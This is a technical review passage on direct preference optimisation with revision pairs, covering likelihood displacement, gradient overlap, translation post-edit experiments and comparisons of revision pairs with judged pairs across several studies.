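Suppose training makes the chosen text ten times as probable and the rejected text a tenth as probable. The ratio of their probabilities grows 100-fold. It also grows 100-fold if the chosen text becomes half as probable and the rejected text falls to a two-hundredth of its starting probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, both outcomes give a margin of 0.46 and a loss of 0.49. In the second case, both texts become less probable and the lost probability shifts to other answers, which may not be in the data.

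Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the loss favours lowering the probability of the rejected text. In their illustration, the chosen text starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected text with 0.1. The chosen text can become at most 2.5 times as probable, but the rejected text's probability can shrink without limit. As it approaches zero, so does the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen text. Whole paragraphs have tiny probabilities, so a chosen paragraph has far more room to become more probable. The argument shows what the loss permits, but it doesn't explain why real training goes that way.

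Yuan and colleagues look for the explanation in the gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the parameter changes that would raise each one fastest. After one small DPO step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is positive and the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients overlap. The table gives an example of each possible result, in multiples of $C$.

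| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | Overlap | Change in chosen text | Change in rejected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The log-probability margin grows in every row, but only the top row shows what most people expect of DPO. Overlap also slows learning, so the margin grows by 9 in the top row but by 3 in the others. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected text often has the larger gradient, which leads to the result in the middle row, where both texts lose probability. They also showed, in simplified settings, that the overlap grows as the two texts share more tokens.

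The shared opening adds the same amount to both squared lengths and to the overlap, so its size alone can't move a pair from one row to another. But the update that separates "six" from "ten" changes parameters that the opening also depends on, and any change in the opening's probability counts equally in both answers. With a long opening and a one-word edit, this shared change can easily be larger than the difference the pair was meant to train.

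### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the problem its usual name, likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen texts while the training loss also falls. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good. In one of their experiments, Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt, but the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

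In worse cases, training raised the probability of answers that meant the opposite of the preferred one. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never", among others. These experiments used one prompt and one-token answers, so the cause can't be long texts or conflicting examples.

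A model scores each candidate token by how well the token's vector matches the model's current internal state. DPO pushes that state along the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with refusing, and the vector for "Yes" may happen to match it, in which case DPO raises the score of "Yes".

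For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score that also takes account of context. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected texts, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen text's probability, known as displacement. When models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores, ranking the UltraFeedback subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the chosen texts gained probability. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a measure, did not predict displacement.

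That result counts against edit distance as a general explanation, but it leaves the question open for revision pairs. UltraFeedback's pairs are separate answers, and even the most similar ones may have less in common than a draft and its one-word correction. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also notes that researchers who attribute the effect to similar pairs have measured similarity in different ways.

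CHES also depends on length. If every internal state were the same unit vector, the score would be $L_w(L_l - L_w)$, where $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths in tokens of the preferred and rejected texts. Cutting a 120-token draft to 100 tokens would then give a score of +2,000, and padding a 100-token draft to 120 would give −2,400. Real states vary, but Razin and colleagues found that the rejected text was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. So, other things being equal, a reviser who tightens drafts may cause more displacement than one who pads them.

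Preference training meant to make models refuse unsafe prompts can make them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two models each answer unsafe prompts twice, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. The models were already fairly cautious, so for over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did.

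Those pairs were independent samples rather than edits, but a reviser who rewrites a blunt refusal as a polite one creates the same kind of pair that caused the problem. Displacement is also a particular risk in maths, where few answers are correct, so most of the lost probability will go to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be harmless in general conversation.

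### Attempts to control the movement

More explanations have appeared since. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's implicit scores, which don't account for the answers missing from the data, and proposes a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two texts constant. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes a general fall in both texts' probabilities from two other patterns: probability concentrating on answers the model already favoured, and extra suppression of already improbable answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to DPO that would stop both probabilities from falling towards zero.

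A simpler remedy is to add a reason for the chosen text to stay probable. Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen text falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(m - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big)\Big).$$

When the two texts in a pair share an opening, this partly protects the opening's probability, because the loss now rises if that probability falls. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still reach its minimum when the rejected text's probability is driven to zero, even if the chosen text has almost any probability.

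Adding an SFT loss pushes harder on the chosen text. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1, DPO's direct push on the chosen text starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, while SFT's stays at 1. Cho and colleagues warn that training then becomes mostly imitation and can move the model far from its reference. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected text's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and starting values. Once the rejected text is rare, making it rarer lowers the loss by almost nothing, so the chosen text's probability has to rise to reduce the loss further.

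Other methods choose which tokens to train on. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, found that 69 of the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary made up 85.9% of the wording shared by the chosen and rejected answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They left such tokens in the text but removed them from the margin. This reduced the overlap between the chosen and rejected gradients at every checkpoint they measured, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% with ordinary DPO to 52.8%.

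Common tokens carry little information about preference on average. When Saini and colleagues cut answers down to their frequent tokens, a reward model agreed with the human label on 51.7% of pairs, barely better than chance. When they removed those tokens instead, agreement was 61.4%. But these averages come from separately written answers and may mislead for revisions. Their mask for one dataset covers "a", "the", "is", "are" and the comma, which proofreaders often change. The correction would then have no direct weight in the loss, though later words would still contribute to it. Much of the wording that the two versions share is also distinctive vocabulary, which the mask would keep.

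Fodeh and colleagues' method suits small edits better. They worked on extracting structured records from text, where a right and a wrong record may differ by a single label among dozens of brackets and field names. They made each pair by slightly damaging a correct record, which reverses the usual order of a revision but leaves no doubt about which record is better. Even so, plain DPO gave erratic results. On messages between patients and clinicians, its main labelling score ranged from 5.1 points below SFT's for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3.4 points above for a 14-billion-parameter one.

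Their remedy adds an SFT loss only for chosen tokens to which the model gives a probability below 0.87, so it covers uncertain tokens in both the shared opening and the edit. On the same two models, it scored 5.4 and 6.6 points higher than SFT. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, lowering the threshold to 0.25 cut the main labelling score by 19 points.

A developer can also change which pairs go into DPO. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly different texts, and filter out the rest. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) instead moves difficult pairs to the SFT stage, where the model still learns from their chosen texts. *DCRM* (2025), however, hypothesizes that training works best when useful differences make up a large share of all the differences between two texts. By that standard, a minimal correction is an excellent pair. This conflicts less with Razin and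 colleagues' recommendation than it seems to, because a pair can show clearly what to change and still allow DPO to lower the probabilities of both texts.

### What happened with translation post-edits

Berger and colleagues measured these movements on human edits, using German and Russian post-edits of machine translations. The models they compared included Tower-Base without further training and versions of it trained by SFT on the post-edits, by IPO on the pairs, and by SFT followed by IPO. They checked how often each model gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability per token than the machine translation it corrected, leaving out unedited segments. The table also gives a quality score for the models' own translations, from an automatic metric that doesn't use a reference translation.

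| Training | Post-edit ranked higher, German | Post-edit ranked higher, Russian | Quality, German | Quality, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| SFT | 61.7% | 57.2% | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| IPO | 68.3% | 62.3% | 95.9 | 89.7 |
| SFT, then IPO | 69.9% | 63.0% | 95.9 | 95.6 |

On German, SFT's small improvement in ranking could be due to chance, but the gains from IPO were significant. SFT also made the faulty translations more probable, although the model never saw them in training. The egg example shows how. If SFT makes "Boil the egg for about" 50% more probable and "ten" 20% less probable, the ten-minute draft still becomes 20% more probable overall. In the Russian data, where edits were lighter, SFT raised the probability of the machine translations more than that of the post-edits.

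IPO alone had the opposite effect and lowered the probability of both texts. Berger and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of the machine translation also lowered that of the post-edit, or that the model could only separate the two by shifting probability to other translations. In German, SFT followed by IPO had the desired effect of making the post-edits more probable than at the start while keeping the machine translations near or below their starting probability.

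The Russian column shows that pairs alone can't correct every mistake. Tower-Base often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the sentence it was supposed to translate. Both texts in a pair are translations of the right sentence, so comparing them teaches a model almost nothing about that mistake. IPO raised the quality score by about four points, while SFT raised it by almost ten. None of the training made the ranking reliable either. Even the best German model gave the faulty translation the higher probability in 30% of pairs.

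Berger and colleagues also point out that giving every pair the same target margin is a problem because smaller edits then require larger changes per token. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO trains the model to widen the log-probability gap between the two texts by 5. If fifty tokens differ, each can contribute 0.1. If only the last word differs, that word has to contribute all 5.

### When the revision is worse than the model

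A falling probability for the chosen text may be desirable if the model already writes better answers than the reviser. D’Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a chosen text that scores 8 out of 10, a rejected text that scores 6, and a model whose answers usually score 9. The label is correct, but making the chosen text more probable could make the model worse.

They propose two losses that specify a direction for each text. With $r_w = \beta\log\rho(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\log\rho(y_l)$ for the scores, which start at zero, the losses are

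$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero rewards the model for raising the probability of the chosen text and lowering that of the rejected text. It suits revisions that are better than the model's current output. APO-down rewards lowering the probability of both texts, with a larger drop for the rejected one. It suits revisions that are better than their drafts but no better than the model's current output.

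When the texts in a pair are nearly identical, the two losses also treat the shared opening differently. The opening's log-probability is part of both texts' scores, so each loss's net push on it is the sum of that loss's pushes on the two texts.

| Training | Direct push on the shared opening |
|---|---|
| SFT on the revision | Up |
| DPO | None |
| APO-zero | None at first, then up if both texts fall and the draft falls further |
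| APO-down | Down |

The APO-zero entry follows from the shape of $\sigma$, which is steepest at zero. If $r_w$ has fallen to −0.5 and $r_l$ to −2, the upward push on the chosen text is more than twice the downward push on the rejected one, and the net effect is to raise the probability of the words they share. APO-zero's first step goes in exactly the same direction as DPO's, so it corrects a fall only after it has begun. APO-down is harsher. In the egg example, it lowers the probability of "Boil the egg for about", although nothing is wrong with those words.

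D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the scores of held-out pairs during training. APO-zero consistently produced the highest scores and APO-down the lowest, as intended. DPO's scores resembled APO-zero's early on and APO-down's later. On their AI revisions, the margin moved toward the revisions, but the drafts remained more probable throughout training because the model had written them and gave them much higher probability at the start. APO-zero gave the best benchmark results on those revisions, while APO-down did best on the judged answers from other models, most of which came from models weaker than the one being trained.

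### Learning from corrections to an older system

Translation companies face this problem whenever they replace a system, because their existing post-edits correct the old system's output. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) call such data stale in *StalePO*. They define stale data as post-edits that are better than the new model's output on a few aspects of quality but worse on most of the others.

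Researchers at Amazon studied this with GPT-OSS 120B, a newer open-weight model, and post-edits of older systems' output. The editors had stayed close to the text they were given. In the Hindi data, 55% of post-edits were closer in wording to the old system's output than to the new model's, and 24% were closer to the new model's. The researchers kept about 24,000 Hindi pairs in which the editor had made the style more conversational or corrected the punctuation, because the new model still did both badly.

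Their loss, StalePO, has three components. It starts from APO-down, so it tends to lower both the post-edit and the old translation, and to lower the old translation more. An anchor then protects the new model's own translation $y_b$, sampled before training, with the penalty

$$\lambda\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right).$$

This is zero unless the model's own translation becomes less probable than it was. The third component measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's, sums this over every position, and adds the total to each text's score. Lowering the score then also requires the model to stay close to the reference at each position, which discourages it from putting all the freed probability on a few tokens.

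Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 5,000 test translations on seven checks, including accuracy, fluency and the company's style guide. The table shows changes in pass rates for Hindi, in percentage points relative to the untrained model. The last column is the share of translations that passed all seven checks.

| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
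| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with token-level term | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO with anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| APO-down | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| APO-down with anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three) | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

No single component did much on its own. APO-down without an anchor drifted increasingly far from the model's own translations, as one would expect from a loss that lowers the probability of good shared words along with bad ones. Adding the anchor produced about half of the final gain, and adding the token-level term produced the rest. When Dhaipule and colleagues removed only the anchor, the results stayed close to those of the untrained model. They call all three components jointly necessary, which is too strong, because APO-down and the anchor gained 7.4 points without the token-level term. They also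 don't report results for the anchor and the token-level term without APO-down.

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points on all seven checks together, so the improvement isn't just a quirk of the model judge. They also found that accuracy fell by 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 by the judge's scoring. Most of the lost accuracy came from minor cases of words left untranslated. The editors' conversational style helped up to a point, but the model overdid it, as with the British spelling in the earlier example.

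On Turkish, where the researchers used 10,000 unfiltered pairs and the model started out stronger, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2. Human translators didn't check that result. Each figure comes from a single training run, with repeated sampling only at the test stage, so it isn't clear how much the gains would vary across runs.

Measuring success by similarity to the post-edits would have reversed the conclusion. SFT raised BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4. The references were post-edits of the old system's output, so a model scored well if its translations resembled that output with the mistakes corrected.

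StalePO is not a general replacement for the methods that worked for Berger and colleagues. Their German post-edits scored 95.6 on the quality metric, against 94.3 for the untrained model's translations, so it made sense to train the model to imitate the post-edits. Dhaipule and colleagues say that their loss is wrong for post-edits that are better than the model's output in every respect, and that the model can learn nothing from it when the model's output is already better in every respect.

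To find out which of these situations applies, a developer needs to compare the revisions with fresh answers from the current model rather than with their drafts, and repeat the comparison after each upgrade. A single dataset may contain both kinds of pair, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to choose between the two losses for each pair, though they haven't tested the idea.

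## Revision pairs compared with judged pairs

Revision pairs can help a model when it is trained with one loss and harm it with another, so a fair comparison with judged pairs has to try several losses on each kind of data. It should also use the same prompts and, ideally, the same texts. The four datasets that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built from 32,000 shared prompts come closest to meeting these conditions, although their texts differ as well as their labels.

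### Four datasets, five losses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with five losses, making 18 passes over the data at $\beta = 0.1$. After every pass they tested the model on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers taken from 16 older benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 41.45%, about 17 points below GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the change from that score, in percentage points, at the best of the 18 checkpoints. KTO-pair pushes the two texts' scores to opposite sides of a moving threshold, which measures how far the whole model has drifted from its reference.

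| Training pairs | SFT | DPO | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision pairs | +0.65 | +0.55 | +2.15 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Judged pairs, own answers | +0.65 | +4.00 | +2.45 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Judged pairs, others' answers | −1.95 | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Source-labelled pairs | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

Revision pairs produced the best result, a gain of 7.65 points with APO-zero, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The best result with the model's own judged answers was a gain of 4.65 points. With plain DPO, however, the judged pairs did better, gaining 4.00 points compared with only 0.55 for the revision pairs.

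With source-labelled pairs, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote fresh answers instead of edits, every loss that used the rejected text made the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that revisions work because they differ from their drafts in fewer irrelevant ways. The evidence for this is good but limited. It supports editing the draft over writing a fresh answer when a stronger model supplies the winner and nobody checks the label. The evidence on whether revision pairs beat judged pairs is weaker.

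The SFT column also contains errors. The best score, average and standard deviation for revision pairs are identical to those for the model's own judged answers, although the training texts were different. For others' answers, the column lists the best checkpoint as worse than the average one (−1.95 against −1.63), which is impossible. On a second version of the test, SFT on revisions gained 2.70 points, and SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers gained 5.05. Fresh answers may therefore be better texts to imitate, even though they worked less well than revisions when paired with the drafts.

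### How much of the lead is luck

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same questions they used to report its score, which favours runs whose scores vary more between checkpoints. With APO-zero on revisions, the average gain over all 18 checkpoints was 2.93 points, with a standard deviation of 1.98. If the checkpoints had differed only by independent random noise, the best of 18 would still have scored about 3.6 points above the average.

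The averages are a fairer guide. The next table gives them for the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, which use different questions. It also gives the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, the conversation benchmark.

| Training pairs | DPO, June | DPO, August | Best loss, June | Best loss, August | AlpacaEval 2, best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision pairs | −1.68 | +2.77 | +2.93 | +4.39 | +5.08 |
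| Judged pairs, own answers | +0.56 | +2.71 | +1.60 | +3.06 | +7.63 |
| Judged pairs, others' answers | −0.74 | +2.85 | +0.64 | +3.52 | +2.94 |
| Source-labelled pairs | −6.94 | −4.40 | +0.49 | +2.73 | +6.99 |

With the best loss for each dataset, training on revisions still scores 1.3 points higher than training on the model's own judged answers in both the June and August versions. With DPO, revisions score lower in June and tie in August. The damage from DPO on source-labelled pairs appears in both versions and is far too large to be explained by the choice of checkpoint.

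The test is also limited by its size, with only 988 questions in the June version. If each answer is scored as right or wrong and two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between their scores. The 3.0-point lead at the best checkpoints then has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 6.1, without correcting for the selection of those checkpoints. Each combination of data and loss had only one training run.

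More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. The model probably didn't learn the answers from its reviser, because accuracy also rose to 42.4% after training on judged pairs of the model's own answers. A change in how readily the model gives a definite answer would explain both increases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the revision-trained model's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%, and accuracy also fell for the best models from the other three datasets.

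Models trained on judged pairs scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on revision pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues prefer MixEval-Hard because it has known answers, and they doubt that AlpacaEval's correction for length works when a model's answers are always long. That objection is fair for the source-labelled result, where answers grew by 1,883 characters. It doesn't explain why the judged pairs did better, since the best model trained on them lengthened its answers by 386 characters, compared with 520 for the best revision-trained model. The 2025 journal version again reports the 7.65-point gain in its abstract and keeps the emphasis on MixEval-Hard.

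An experiment in the paper's appendix also casts doubt on the headline gain. APO-zero gives each text its own term in the loss, so splitting the pairs and training on the texts one at a time leaves the total loss unchanged and changes only how texts are grouped into training steps. Yet splitting the revision pairs cut the average gain from 2.93 to −1.49 points in June and from 4.39 to 1.13 in August, while splitting the model's own judged pairs raised it on both versions. One possible reason is that the pushes on shared wording cancel when a draft and its revision are in the same step, but not when they are in different steps. The result could also be chance, since each setup was run only once. Either way, the headline gain depends on training details unrelated to the quality of the revisions.

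### What changed besides the label

Every revision contains some of GPT-4 Turbo's writing, while the model's own judged pairs contain only Llama's. Some of the revision pairs' lead may therefore come from a better author, as in Tucker and colleagues' simulation.

Nobody compared the revisions with their drafts. The researchers discarded revisions in the wrong format and those that changed the length too much, usually because GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the request. About 29,000 pairs remained, and the share in which the revision was better is unknown. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to compare each draft with its revision, without saying which was which, would have produced judged labels for the same texts. Training separately on each set of labels would have shown how much performance is lost by always treating the revision as better.

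The revisions weren't small, despite the request for minimal changes. Turning a draft into its revision took 1,108 single-character edits on average, compared with 1,258 for turning one of the model's own answers into another. The two texts in a revision pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two of the model's own answers. Changing "ten" to "six" in the egg example, by contrast, leaves 86% of the distinct words in common. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about one-word corrections, which are the pairs most likely to suffer from the movements in probability described above.

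### A better winner or a bigger difference

A good revision improves a dataset in two ways: it adds a better text, and it creates a difference in quality that the model can learn from. Pan and colleagues tried to separate these effects using answers scored by a reward model. When they improved both the chosen and rejected texts while keeping the gap between them roughly constant, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the chosen texts and widened the gap by substituting worse rejected ones, the score rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

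They also found some benefit in using the trained model's own answers as rejected texts, which is common in revision pairs. When such answers made up a tenth of the data, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen texts, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. On this evidence, a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on better revisions before looking for worse drafts.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the difference between the chosen and rejected texts. They argue that a pair can improve a model that already writes better than the chosen text, as long as the chosen text is better than the rejected one in some useful respect. Their simplest test counted bold section headings rather than measuring quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer, while every training text had two or three.

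| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards writing three headings, whereas DPO taught it to keep adding headings until nearly every word was one. The density ratio predicts the same runaway growth for a reviser's British spelling, and here it occurred in a real model from a difference of only one heading. A reviser who adds a single heading to each draft could have the same effect.

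A consistent direction from rejected to chosen answers can also be useful for training. Geng and colleagues took Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, and trained it on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer was always chosen over a 1.5-billion-parameter one's. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the preference data its developers had built for it, with answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised the average to 63.0. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the Qwen pairs lower than those in the developers' data, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44.

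Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model, so the two sets of results need reconciling. They may differ partly because both effects level off. When Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, a larger average gap helped until it reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then made little difference. Improving the chosen texts helped until they were about as good as the model's own. Pan and colleagues' gaps may already have been wide enough. Their gains also appeared mostly on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks.

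Light edits probably fall below 0.55, but that threshold comes from separately written answers, where many other differences can obscure a small gap. A smaller gap might be enough in a pair that differs in little else. No one has measured the threshold for revisions.

Two of the 21 pairings made the model worse. In these, answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen were preferred over answers from the 32-billion or the 14-billion version. The larger model's answers were better on average, but both answers in a pair were far better than the model being trained could write, and training lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour. The same could happen to a small model trained on a strong reviser's corrections to a strong system's drafts.

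In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that if each text's probability could change separately, a DPO step would raise it whenever the text's recorded win rate exceeded the rate the model predicts. A revision that is always recorded as the winner would therefore become more probable, however bad it is. If a judge picked the winners, a bad revision would sometimes lose. In their experiments, training on a single pair matched the theory, but training on many pairs at once lowered the probability of many chosen texts.

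### Useful differences as a share of all differences

*DCRM* combines the gap in quality with the similarity of the texts in a single measure for each pair,

$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward-model score, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one text into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if its winner is much better and the texts are otherwise alike. If the reward model prefers the rejected text, the score is negative.

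Across datasets, the average of this measure correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances, so more similar texts were associated with larger gains. The researchers then used the measure to re-pair existing answers, instead of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest as usual. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers, this cut the average edit distance from 434 tokens to 356. It also improved the model's results on every dataset they tried, even though the reward gaps were smaller in some of them.

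A good minimal edit should do very well on this measure, but $p$ makes this less certain. A model usually assigns its own draft a higher probability than the revision, so a pair can be close in wording and far apart in probability. The pairs in the experiments were also far from minimal edits. Even after re-pairing, the most similar dataset averaged 339 token edits per pair.

### The same texts with different labels

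Two of these studies test fixed labels more cleanly because they labelled the same texts in two ways. Both used pairs labelled by source rather than revision pairs.

Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o re-judge the pairs in which the larger Qwen model's answer was always labeled the winner, and GPT-4o agreed with the label 80.5% of the time. *DCRM* paired answers from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and trained models either on a reward model's choices or on the rule that Gemma's answer always wins. The reward model chose Gemma's answer in roughly 70% of pairs.

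| Trained model | Test | Before training | Fixed labels | Judged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AlpacaEval | 12.6 | 13.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 10.3 | 20.0 |

Judging the pairs did not improve results for the Tülu model. The smallest Llama model clearly improved on AlpacaEval when trained on judged pairs, but clearly got worse when trained with fixed labels. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, it scored slightly higher with fixed labels (14.9 against 13.6).

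The difference between 80% and 70% agreement can't be the whole explanation, because Tucker and colleagues' model learned about equally well with over a third of its labels wrong. The kind of error must matter too. When Gemma's answer is always preferred, the labels favor every habit that distinguishes Gemma from Mistral, whereas a judge sometimes prefers Mistral's answer and breaks the pattern. The revision rule favors a reviser's habits in the same way.

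### Post-edits and independent human scores

The closest thing to a test of human revisions against independent human judgments comes from translation. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) used professional post-edits to adapt an existing quality estimation model to commercial translation. Quality estimation models score a translation without seeing a reference version.

In an initial check on a sample of English–German edits, German-speaking language-technology specialists preferred the human post-edit to the machine translation in 61% of comparisons, preferred the machine translation in 14%, and judged the rest ties. Excluding ties, the human post-edit won 81% of comparisons. Automatic post-edits of the same translations won 43% and lost 26%, a win rate of 62% excluding ties. Assuming that the revision is better would therefore have been much less reliable for automatic post-edits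 than for human ones.

Hämmerl and colleagues then turned post-edits into training data in two ways. They used the usual revision pairs, and they also scored each machine translation by how closely it resembled its post-edit, with an extra penalty if the editor had corrected a number or a web address. The table compares the estimators on three tests. Agreement with human scores is a rank correlation, measured on 3,000 translations that professionals had scored without editing them. The last column uses pairs of translations that came from competing systems and had received clearly different human scores.

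| Training data | Picks the post-edit over its draft | Agreement with human scores | Picks the better of two separate translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 0.107 | 66.2% |
| Revision pairs | 66.9% | 0.044 | 63.9% |
| Scores from the amount of editing | 51.1% | 0.145 | 65.5% |
| Both | 59.6% | 0.135 | 67.6% |

Revision pairs made the estimator much better at spotting post-edits and worse at everything else in the table. Agreement with human scores fell because pairs never compare translations of different sentences, so training could compress all the scores into a narrow band. This problem would affect judged pairs too.

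That can't explain the last column, where both translations are of the same sentence. The estimator lost 2.3 points there, which suggests that some of what it learned about post-edits doesn't apply to translations produced separately. The drop is small and comes from one training run, and the test texts came from a different field. Still, a developer who had measured only how often the estimator preferred the post-edit would have seen a gain of almost 14 points and missed the drop.

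In tests with planted errors, the estimator learned unevenly. After Hämmerl and colleagues changed how it processes special characters, training on pairs raised its accuracy on French non-breaking spaces from 8% to 82%. But its accuracy at rejecting a translation with a wrong digit in a long number fell from 81% to 33%, meaning it usually rated the wrong number higher. Adding the scores raised this accuracy to 89%, partly because of the penalty for corrected numbers. Information about how much the editor changed, which revision pairs omit, seems to have preserved the estimator's earlier abilities.

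### Human edits and human choices for the same answers

A direct comparison would need people's edits and people's choices for the same answers. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the raw material for one. Annotators wrote feedback on two models' answers to each prompt, and other annotators then edited some of the answers to address it. The edited set of 14,461 answers excludes those that most annotators had called perfect, which needed no editing, and those rated not helpful, which needed rewriting from scratch.

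Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues classed these as bad edits and had the work redone. For 3,274 answers, they built preference data in which the good edit is preferred to either a bad edit or the unedited answer. The pairs with an unedited answer are revision pairs. The other pairs show a risk of the revision rule, which would have labelled the bad edits as better than the originals too. However, the labels record whether an editor followed the feedback, and nobody reports whether readers would have preferred the bad edits to the originals.

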